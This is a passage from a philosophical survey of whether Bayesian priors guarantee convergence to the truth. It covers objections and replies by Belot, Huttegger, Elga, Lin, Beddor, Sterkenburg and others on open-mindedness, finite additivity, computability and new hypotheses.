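Huttegger gives up the third claim. He points out that nobody can be open-minded about everything, since that would require positive credence in each of uncountably many streams. A prior that is not open-minded about a hypothesis will make the agent certain, after some finite run, that the hypothesis is true or that it is false. Such certainty can be reasonable, though it sounds dogmatic. In an example that Huttegger credits to James Joyce, someone thinks a coin has a fixed bias equal to some fraction from 0 to 1 inclusive, and gives positive credence to each such fraction. After one head and one tail, this person is certain that the coin will not eventually land the same way forever, and there seems nothing wrong with this opinion.

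Belot gives a counterexample to any general ban on open-minded priors. Suppose a series of measurements records which of two points on Hyperion, a moon of Saturn, is closer to the planet's centre. You think the moon's motion is probably chaotic but might be periodic in some very complicated way. It is hard to believe that rationality requires you to let some finite set of measurements settle the question permanently. Huttegger's observation shows that open-mindedness isn't always a virtue, but Belot needs only some cases in which it is permissible.

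Huttegger's second, deeper objection is that topology is a theory of closeness and limits, while probability is a theory of rational belief, so it is unclear why a set's topological size should affect how confident we are that the stream belongs to it. Zaffora Blando is right that this notion of typicality has a respectable history in statistics, since Freedman used it to study when priors are consistent. But that history does not explain why an agent should doubt her success because an imaginary player could steer the stream towards failure. Nielsen and Stewart strengthen Belot's argument, but they agree that it lacks such an explanation.

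Huttegger also proposes to remove the failure set altogether. He notes that if a prior has full support, every finite run of observations can continue into either a success or a failure, so no observation could tell us which kind of stream we are in. He adopts a framework of Andrei Kolmogorov's, in which events like "the first three tosses land heads" are basic and complete streams are not. Two sets of streams count as the same event if the agent gives credence 0 to their difference. Since the agent gives the failure set credence 0, it counts as the impossible event, and convergence has no exceptions.

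This way of counting events is less successful, because the prior, not the limits of observation, determines which differences disappear. No finite run can distinguish periodic streams from the rest, but they remain different events for Olga because she gives both positive credence. For Ben, who gives periodic streams zero credence, "the stream is periodic" becomes the same event as a contradiction. Anyone who suspects that Ben has dismissed a real possibility will suspect that counting events this way does so too.

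### Agreement as the mark of modesty

In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Jessi Cisewski and colleagues argue that Belot's topological standard is itself immodest. They consider two conditions on priors. The first forbids giving credence 1 to a meagre set. This excludes everyone with exchangeable credences, including Ben and Ann, because they are all certain that the proportion of heads will tend to some limit. The second requires credence 0 in every meagre set. An agent who satisfies it must be certain that the proportion will swing forever between 0 and 1, and no observation can change her mind.

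These are excellent reasons not to impose either condition, and no countably additive prior can satisfy even the first. But these reasons do not refute the version of the argument that requires only that doubt be permitted, since someone can think that doubt is sometimes reasonable without thinking that Ben and Ann are irrational.

Cisewski and colleagues also propose a different test of modesty, based on how far an agent's opinions allow shared evidence to resolve her disagreements with other people. Someone who thinks every morning that the world will probably end that afternoon is coherent but immodest by this test, because everyday evidence can reconcile her with only a few fellow pessimists. Investigators whose opinions begin too far apart can each give a little credence to the others' views. If the group is countable and each member gives some weight to every member's prior, they will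 all assign credence 0 to the same events. By the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, they are then certain that their opinions will merge, even if each keeps 99 per cent of her credence in her original view.

This is an attractive ideal for scientists, but it addresses a different question from Belot's. If another agent agrees with Olga about which events have credence 0, both will dismiss her failure set, so their agreement gives neither a reason to think the stream is outside it. Coherence also doesn't require a willingness to accommodate others, so a strict subjective Bayesian can admire that willingness but cannot call people irrational for lacking it.

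### Giving up countable additivity

Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, rejects the first claim instead. He argues that if rationality does not require countable additivity, Bayesians can permit even extreme doubt about whether they will reach the truth. His example is a coin that appears to have one bias over any finite run of tosses but whose long-run proportion of heads matches a different bias.

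Cisewski and colleagues describe such a coin as changing its bias once, at a toss that de Finetti's infinite lottery selects. Hugo has credence 1/2 that the bias changes from 0.1 to 0.9 and credence 1/2 that it changes from 0.9 to 0.1. Suppose it actually changes from 0.1 to 0.9 after toss 100, and the results match the biases exactly:

| Tosses seen | Heads so far | Hugo's credence that the proportion will tend to 0.9 |
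|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | almost 1 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 300 | 190 | almost 0 |

Hugo has credence 0 that the lottery selects any particular toss, so he is always certain that the change is still to come. When he sees mostly heads, he concludes that the coin started with a bias of 0.9 and will later change to 0.1. After 300 tosses, his odds against the truth are about 10⁷⁶ to 1, and they keep growing. Even before the first toss, he has credence 1 that he will end up certain of the wrong answer.

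Cisewski and colleagues deny that Hugo is humble. For any toss you name, he is certain that the change will come later, so he expects his opinion at that toss to be close to the truth. This is correct but compatible with what Elga says. Hugo's posteriors, like those of Iris, who also relied on de Finetti's lottery, converge in probability but not almost surely. He trusts his opinion at every particular date, yet he is certain that it will eventually go wrong. It's hard to see this as the sensible modesty Belot had in mind.

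The problem is worse if the coin is fair until the change and then has a bias of either 0.1 or 0.9. The tosses before the change give no evidence about which bias will follow, and the agent is always certain that the change has not happened yet. Her credence in each long-run proportion therefore stays at 1/2 whatever she sees. Two people who disagreed about the later bias could never resolve it by watching the coin.

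Nielsen and Stewart defend Elga's approach and extend it. Elga needed only one prior that gives positive credence to one residual failure set. They prove that some finitely additive priors give positive credence to *every* residual failure set they have. They describe two ways of constructing such priors:

- Take a finitely additive function that gives every set either 0 or 1, and gives 1 to every residual set. Mix it with any ordinary prior, such as Ann's.
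- Keep any coherent credences about finite runs, and extend them to the infinite future so that every residual set gets credence 1. Ben, for example, could keep all his opinions about the first million tosses and still be certain that the proportion of heads will swing forever.

In *Deceptive credences*, Ruobin Gong and colleagues examine what happens when agents with these priors learn. Suppose an agent uses the first method, giving 0.8 to Ann's view and 0.2 to the function whose values are all 0 or 1. Let *Swing* be the hypothesis that the proportion of heads swings forever between 0 and 1. Ann gives *Swing* credence 0 and the other function gives it 1, so the agent's initial credence in it is 0.2.

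The other function gives 1 to exactly one run of each length and 0 to the rest, and these runs are the opening segments of a single stream. As soon as the tosses depart from that stream, only Ann's view remains, and the agent's credence in *Swing* drops to 0 and stays there. The agent is certain that the tosses will depart from it at some point. So if *Swing* is true, she will become certain that it is false, and at the outset she has credence 0.2 that this will happen.

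Gong and colleagues refuse to call this modesty. When the agent becomes certain that *Swing* is false, her certainty feels the same, and she acts on it in the same way, whether or not she is right. Her initial doubt has some effect, since it would lead her to pay 19 cents for a $1 bet on *Swing* before the first toss. But once the tosses leave the favoured stream, she loses that doubt without having found any evidence against *Swing*, and she holds exactly Ann's opinions with the same confidence.

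The second method has a different drawback. An agent who is certain of *Swing* from the start stays certain of it even if heads come up half the time for a billion tosses. Suppose instead that she gives this certainty a weight of only 0.2 and Ann's view a weight of 0.8, and that the two assign the same probability to every finite run. She then avoids false certainty about *Swing*, but only because she can't learn anything about it. No observation favours either one, so her credence in *Swing* stays at 0.2 forever.

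These results do not cover every finitely additive prior, and Gong and colleagues leave open how often deception occurs with the second method. But the results show that giving positive credence to one's failures is not enough for reasonable modesty. Anyone who follows Elga must therefore say which failures of convergence are acceptable, as well as give up the arguments for countable additivity.

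### Which questions the objection affects

Zaffora Blando keeps countable additivity and asks how widespread the problem is. For agents with full support, the answer depends on how the truth about a question is related to finite runs of data:

| Kind of question | Example | Streams on which posteriors converge to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Some fixed number of tosses settles it | Do the first 100 tosses include more heads than tails? | All of them |
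| Finite data could refute it, or could verify it | Will every toss land heads? | A residual set |
| More complex | Is the stream periodic? | Sometimes a residual set, sometimes a meagre one |

The first row also covers measurements of any quantity that finite data can approximate to any precision, such as a number whose binary digits the agent sees one by one. In the second row, Ben fails on the all-heads stream because he always gives that stream credence 0. Any other stream contains a tail, which refutes the hypothesis and leads him to the truth. This row's result extends to questions that some method could decide in the limit, changing its answer only finitely many times on each stream.

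Typical success is also guaranteed for quantities that an algorithm can compute to any accuracy on a suitable set of streams to which the agent gives credence 1. Zaffora Blando identifies streams that guarantee convergence for all such quantities, namely those that are *Kurtz random* relative to the agent's prior. A stream is Kurtz random if it belongs to every set to which the prior gives probability 1 and whose members an algorithm could eventually recognize from finite runs. If the prior has full support, these streams form a residual set.

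Periodicity belongs in the last row because no finite run of any stream settles whether the stream is periodic. Ben fails on only countably many streams, a meagre set, while Olga fails on a residual set. So whether failure is typical, as in Belot's result, depends on the prior as well as the question. But Zaffora Blando proves that every computable prior with full support has typical failures on some questions of this complexity. One such question is whether the stream is Martin-Löf random relative to that prior, meaning that it passes every algorithmic test for atypical streams. An agent with that prior is always certain that the stream is random, but she is right only on a meagre set of streams.

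An ordinary statistical question can cause the same trouble as a contrived one. Suppose Ann wants to know whether the proportion of heads will tend to a value above 1/2. On a stream whose proportion swings forever between 0 and 1, the correct answer is no, but her credence in "yes" keeps returning to nearly 1. Such streams form a residual set, so her failures are topologically typical. A Bayesian who keeps countable additivity must therefore say that Ann may dismiss all these streams despite the set's topological size. Belot must explain why the mere possibility of steering a coin's results in this way makes it reasonable to doubt that the proportion of heads will converge.

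## Further constraints on priors proposed to secure learning

Some philosophers want to add requirements beyond coherence that would exclude priors like Ben's and Cleo's. A subjective Bayesian can always reply that people who violate these requirements are still coherent. Several of the proposals also have problems that would trouble non-subjectivists.

### Indifference

Cleo violates the principle of indifference, because she has no reason to favour one data stream over the others. But what the principle requires can depend on how you describe the possibilities. Suppose you know only that a square's sides are between 1 and 4 cm long. If you spread your credence evenly over the possible lengths, your credence that the side is at most 2 cm is (2 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 1/3. The area is between 1 and 16 cm², and it is at most 4 cm² exactly when the side is at most 2 cm. If you spread your credence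 evenly over the possible areas, your credence in the same proposition is (4 − 1)/(16 − 1), or 1/5.

Roger White replied in 2009 that the mistake lies in the judgements of equal evidential support, before any credences are assigned. Suppose your evidence supports a side of 1 to 2 cm and a side of 2 to 3 cm equally, and also supports an area of 1 to 4 cm² and an area of 4 to 7 cm² equally. A side of 1 to 2 cm means an area of 1 to 4 cm², and a side of 2 to 3 cm means an area of 4 to 9 cm². Your evidence would then support "4 to 7 cm²" just as strongly as "4 to 9 cm²", although the second range includes the first and more. So at least one of the judgements of equal support is wrong, and the principle applies only where such judgements are right. This saves the principle from contradiction. But Beddor points out in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* that White holds that there is always one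 right way to divide up the possibilities without telling us what it is.

For learning, this kind of ambiguity is often harmless. Ann spreads her credence evenly over the coin's possible biases. Someone who instead spreads theirs evenly over the chance of two heads in a row, which is the square of the bias, starts with credence 2/3 in heads. But after 80 heads in 100 tosses, their credence is 0.796 and Ann's is 0.794. An even spread over whole sequences, however, prevents learning, since it gives Ben's credences. Beddor considers this threat of scepticism more fundamental than the problem about the square, because before you have any evidence, nothing favours a world where induction works over a world where it fails. A rule meant to exclude Ben's credences could therefore require everyone to have them.

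### Requirements on posteriors

Conditionalization connects priors to posteriors, so constraining either one constrains the other. In *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*, Lin (2025) builds on this connection with an approach called forward-looking Bayesianism, which holds that we should first decide how opinions ought to respond to evidence, then work back to the priors that would make them respond that way.

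Lin's main example is a scientist who asks whether all ravens are black, and assumes that if some are not, one of these will eventually turn up. Let a be the scientist's prior credence that all are black, and pₙ the credence that the nth raven observed will be the first that is not. After n black ravens, the posterior in "all black" is

a / [1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)].

A norm that Lin calls Simple Convergence requires the posterior in the true answer to tend to 1 in every case that the scientist's assumption allows. If some raven is not black, the posterior reaches 1 as soon as a non-black one is observed. If all are black, the posterior tends to 1 only if a is above 0 and a + p₁ + p₂ + … = 1. For example, someone with a = 0.01 and pₙ = 0.99/2ⁿ has a posterior of 0.91 after ten black ravens and 0.9999 after twenty. The credence that the *next* raven will be black is at least as high, so the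 norm secures a form of induction.

It also excludes some merely finitely additive priors. Suppose a is 0.01, the pₙ add up to 0.5, and the remaining 0.49 goes to the hypothesis that de Finetti's infinite lottery selects the first raven that is not black. The posterior probability of "all black" then never rises above 0.02. Many Bayesians assume countable additivity and derive convergence from it, whereas Lin starts from convergence and derives the part of countable additivity required for the problem.

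If we apply the norm to the question whether every toss will land heads, it excludes Ben and Cleo, who both give that hypothesis credence 0. But it also excludes Ann for the same reason, and most people would consider her a good learner. Lin can reply that the right standard depends on the question, since on Lin's view people should meet the highest standard of convergence achievable for their problem. If the problem is to estimate the bias, this standard might require only that credence gather around the true value, as Ann's does.

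The norm is also too weak to exclude a prior very similar to Cleo's. Suppose Cleo moves 0.001 of her credence from her special stream to the stream that always lands heads. She now satisfies the norm, but after a hundred heads she is still 99.8 per cent confident that the next toss will land tails. A prior that made the same bad prediction at the billionth toss instead would also satisfy the norm.

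This is a version of the old complaint that in the long run we are all dead. Lin replies that convergence norms do not require us to care about what we will believe in the remote future. They come from thought experiments, like those about brains in vats, which nobody dismisses for being unrealistic. Someone who has seen an enormous number of ravens, all of them black, surely ought to be at least 90 per cent confident that all ravens are black. We may not know how many ravens it takes, but we can say that there is some number after which the credence should stay above 0.9. The same seems true of 0.99 and every other threshold below 1, which is what it means for the credence to converge to 1. Because conditionalization links our present credences to those we would have in the imagined case, our judgement about that case constrains our credences now.

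Lin is right that convergence norms have consequences for our present credences. But the argument starts from the judgement that an enormous sample is enough, and replaces it with the weaker claim that some finite sample is enough. The weaker claim puts no limit on the sample's size, which matters to people with little time. Even a prior that requires a trillion ravens satisfies it. Lin suggests that one could add requirements on the speed of convergence, but those would need their own defence, and we cannot work out what speed to require from the thought experiment.

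Subjectivists also object that if Ben accepts the norm, he must change his prior without new evidence, which conditionalization forbids. Lin answers that this objection would count equally against regularity and deference to chance, because people can violate those norms too. Bayesian norms describe an ideal state and do not settle which norm to break when someone has already fallen short of it. People also do not begin with credences in everything. When they form opinions on a new question, conditionalization does not yet apply, and a norm about posteriors can guide them.

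Lin's most ambitious example concerns fitting a curve to noisy data without assuming that the curve has any particular form. Model k contains the curves that are flat on each of 2ᵏ equal pieces of the horizontal axis and jump between them. A larger k allows a closer fit but makes the model more complex. Diaconis and Freedman proved in 1998 that if a countably additive prior spreads some credence throughout every model, it can guarantee convergence to the true curve only if its credences in the models shrink faster than 1/k! as k grows. Lin regards this as a justification of Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. Coherence provides no such justification. A subjectivist can accept the theorem as advice for people who want their curve-fitting to converge, but deny that those who don't follow it are irrational.

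### Reliability

Beddor also proposes a constraint beyond coherence, but one that depends on facts about the agent's surroundings. Reliabilists in traditional epistemology hold that a belief is justified if it tends to be true across relevantly similar situations, whether or not the believer can tell. Beddor extends this to credences by replacing truth with accuracy. A prior's reliability is its average accuracy over the relevantly similar possible worlds, and the prior is justified only if this average is high enough. Beddor tentatively suggests that "high enough" means as high as the agent can achieve.

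Suppose Cleo's special stream does not occur in any nearby world. If accuracy is 1 minus the squared distance from the truth, her credence of 0.9 in that stream scores 0.19 in each of these worlds, while a credence of 0 would score 1. The rule also excludes 99 per cent confidence that the moon is made of green cheese, which regularity permits. And it explains what is wrong with expecting emeralds to be grue, since most unobserved emeralds in worlds like ours are green.

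Beddor proves that if there are finitely many relevant worlds, the most reliable prior under any strictly proper score gives each of them equal credence and all other worlds credence 0. For example, if a coin's first toss lands heads in three quarters of the relevant worlds, the most reliable credence in heads is 0.75. This revives a limited principle of indifference, with the relevant worlds supplying the right way to divide up the possibilities.

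However, this ideal can be met by being well adapted to one's surroundings, which is different from being able to learn. If coins are fair in all the nearby worlds, Ben's refusal to learn about their bias does him no harm. Also, someone with the ideal prior could never discover that she was in a world to which it gives credence 0. The actual world cannot get credence 0 if the relevant worlds are the ones close to it, since it is one of them. But Beddor also considers using the worlds where conditions are *normal* for the agent's faculties, and these might not include the actual world.

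The following case gives a reason to want the second version. Suppose that in the actual world and all nearby worlds, a benevolent demon makes unobserved emeralds stop being green whenever someone with counter-inductive priors has seen enough green ones. That person's priors are then reliable across nearby worlds. Beddor leaves open whether to accept that these priors are justified or to judge reliability by normal conditions, which would not include demons.

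A subjectivist will object that two people could have the same prior and evidence, and reason in the same way, yet only one would be justified because only one lives in a world where that prior is reliable. Neither could discover this by reflection, whereas they could, in principle, detect incoherence that way. A reliabilist accepts this consequence, so the dispute is partly about what "rational" should mean. A subjectivist can agree that reliable priors are better to have but deny that people who lack them have reasoned badly.

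### Patterns that a computable prior misses

Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that every computable prior fails to learn some computable data stream. A prior is computable if some algorithm calculates its credences, and a data stream is computable if some algorithm produces it. So no requirement on priors can produce a perfect learner if people must be able to calculate their predictions. Putnam was criticizing Carnap's inductive logic, which he took to be an attempt at a "universal learning machine", as Sterkenburg (2018) explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*.

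Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short proof that for any computable prior, there is a computable stream of coin tosses on which an agent with that prior never has credence above 1/2 in the next result, however much of the stream she sees. Each result in the stream is one to which the prior assigns a credence of at most 1/2, given the earlier results. The stream is computable because the prior is.

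If we apply this to Ann and choose tails whenever her credence in heads is exactly 1/2, the results alternate forever, starting with tails. She misses this pattern because she ignores order. We could correct her prior by giving this stream credence 0.01 and her old view 0.99, but then there is a different stream she cannot learn, which starts with heads, then tails, and then alternates forever between tails and heads. However often we correct her prior, there will be another such stream as long as the prior remains computable.

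The problem disappears if we don't require the prior to be computable. Every algorithm has a finite description, so there are only countably many computable priors, and a weighted average of them can give each one positive weight. Someone with this average as a prior would learn every computable pattern. But by Putnam's argument, no algorithm could calculate their credences.

Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin developed a compromise that uses priors whose values an algorithm can approximate from below. Sterkenburg shows that this does not work either, because the resulting predictions lack this property. An algorithm can produce estimates that eventually approach the right prediction, but it cannot determine how close they are. Anyone using it to make a prediction must therefore decide when to stop. If an algorithm decides this, the result is a computable method of prediction and Putnam's argument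 applies again.

### New hypotheses

Since no usable prior covers every hypothesis, it seems sensible to add hypotheses as people think of them. Strict conditionalization does not allow this, because it can never raise a credence of 0. In 1970 Abner Shimony proposed reserving some credence for a "catch-all", which represents all the hypotheses not yet formulated. Each new hypothesis would then get its prior from this reserve. Silvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed several versions of this idea in 2016. In *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) asked whether people who follow these versions will still converge to the truth once somebody has formulated the true hypothesis.

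The agent's forecasts will converge if people eventually stop proposing new hypotheses. But if they keep proposing false ones, even a limited reserve of prior probability for new hypotheses does not guarantee convergence. Suppose a coin is fair, and the true hypothesis has prior 0.5. The other 0.5 is the reserve, of which the first new hypothesis gets a half, the second a quarter, and so on. The tenth gets only about 0.0005. But suppose someone sees 20 tosses and then designs the tenth hypothesis to entail exactly those results. The true hypothesis gives those results a probability of 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million, so the tenth hypothesis is now about a thousand times as probable as the true one. If it gives heads on the next toss a probability of 0.9, the agent's forecast will be badly wrong.

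Further tosses may discredit this hypothesis, but someone can then propose another that fits all the data so far. Hypotheses introduced later have smaller priors, but if they are introduced after enough tosses, their fit to the data outweighs this. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that an endless supply of such overfitted hypotheses can keep the agent's forecasts away from the true chances forever.

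They solve this by combining the limited reserve with a rule about old evidence. When a new hypothesis arrives, the agent treats it as having predicted the past data exactly as well as she did. Its posterior on arrival then equals its prior, so the tenth new hypothesis starts with a credence of about 0.0005 and can gain more only by predicting later tosses well. With this rule, once someone has formulated the true hypothesis, the agent's forecasts of the next observation will converge to the true chances with probability 1. It is an open question whether her forecasts of the whole future also converge. The agent could instead limit the total *posterior* credence that new hypotheses can receive on arrival, but Sterkenburg and de Heide consider this less natural.

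The rule about old evidence would have prevented Einstein from counting Mercury's orbit in favour of general relativity. Lin reports that de Finetti and Savage recommended the opposite in 1972, advising people who take up a new theory to reassign their credences as if they had considered it from the beginning and conditionalized ever since. This advice lets Einstein count Mercury's orbit, but it also gives overfitted hypotheses full credit for data they were designed to fit. A subjectivist who prefers it has to rely on people's good judgement to give contrived hypotheses very low priors, which coherence does not require.

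Adding hypotheses does not escape Putnam's argument either. If an algorithm supplies the new hypotheses and their priors, the whole procedure is a computable method of prediction, so there is a computable stream that it will never learn.

### Whether rationality must serve an end

Lin and Beddor both judge priors by how well they serve the pursuit of truth. De Canson, in *Why Subjectivism?*, calls this approach "telic" and contrasts it with a "poric" one, from a Greek word for the means to an end. Credences are rational on the telic approach if they are related in the right way to the aims of inquiry, and on the poric approach if the agent's means of inquiry warrant them.

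De Canson argues that we have two means of inquiry, reason and observation, and supposes for the sake of argument that both are perfect. Reason can then settle whatever is knowable without experience, including all of logic, and observation can settle what we have observed. But neither determines how confident to be about what we have not observed, such as the next toss of a coin. The poric approach therefore requires certainty about logic and one's evidence, but doesn't require any particular credences about anything else. Even if Cleo would be more accurate with Ann's prior, this doesn't show that anything available to Cleo at the start warranted Ann's prior over her own.

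John Maynard Keynes would have disagreed, because he thought that reason can perceive how strongly evidence supports a prediction, so that reason and observation together warrant particular credences about the unobserved. Ramsey replied that he could not perceive any such relations of support, and he suspected that others could not either, since they agree so little about them. Someone who sides with Ramsey here will find de Canson's conclusion hard to avoid.

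De Canson also argues that Bayesians already think this way when they say nobody should be certain about unobserved matters. Lewis's complaint about stubbornness is not enough to justify this rule because, as Alan Hájek observed, an omniscient god would be certain of everything and be no worse for it. According to de Canson, we differ from the god in that our means of inquiry do not warrant certainty.

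The defence has the serious drawback, which de Canson acknowledges, of making the subjectivist a sceptic about induction, since nothing warrants even a high credence that the sun will rise tomorrow. It also fails to establish the subjective Bayesian claim that Ann's credence in heads and Cleo's are both rational. If nothing warrants either credence, neither is more rational than the other, but on a view that equates being rational with being warranted, one might conclude that neither is rational. Moreover, the usual arguments for the probability axioms and conditionalization appeal to losing money or accuracy, so they are telic too. De Canson defends only the requirements of certainty about logic and evidence, and leaves for later work the requirements that credences add up and that conditional credences stay fixed. A subjectivist who rejects Lin's and Beddor's norms because they are telic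 therefore needs new arguments for most of the coherence norms.

### Finding one's own prior

Even if every coherent prior is permissible, people may not know which one is theirs. Someone asked to estimate an unknown distribution of arbitrary shape would need infinitely many numbers to specify a prior, and nobody has opinions that detailed. Statisticians often choose a prior that is easy to compute. Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Testing for Priors*, proposes a method that keeps coherence as the only requirement but stays closer to the person's beliefs.

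The person first lists streams of results they would find atypical, using a procedure that an algorithm could carry out. The list has stages, each containing only streams from the stage before, so later stages pick out more surprising streams. A prior is *compatible* with the list if it gives stage n a probability of at most 1/2ⁿ. Lopez-Wild proves that every such list has at least one computable compatible prior, and that an algorithm can gradually rule out the incompatible priors.

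Several priors may remain. A person who cannot choose between them can take a weighted average, and each prior in the average assigns probability 1 to the average eventually merging with it. For example, someone undecided between Ann's prior and Ben's could give each a weight of 1/2. After 80 heads in 100 tosses, this person would give Ben's prior almost no weight and would have credence 0.794 that the next toss lands heads.

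The method requires more precision than it seems to. Suppose you think it would be very surprising if the coin always landed heads. If stage n of your list contains the streams that begin with n heads, Ben's prior is compatible with it because he gives n heads a probability of exactly 1/2ⁿ, but Ann's is not, because she gives two heads a probability of 1/3, which is more than 1/4. If stage n instead contains the streams that begin with 2ⁿ heads, both priors are compatible. Both lists fit the same rough feeling, so whether you may learn as Ann does depends only on how quickly the number of heads grows from stage to stage.

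Cleo's prior is compatible with neither list, since she expects the first hundred tosses to land heads. But the lists are supposed to express *her* opinions, and she would write a different one. Her prior is compatible with a list whose stage n contains the streams that begin with 100 + 2ⁿ heads.
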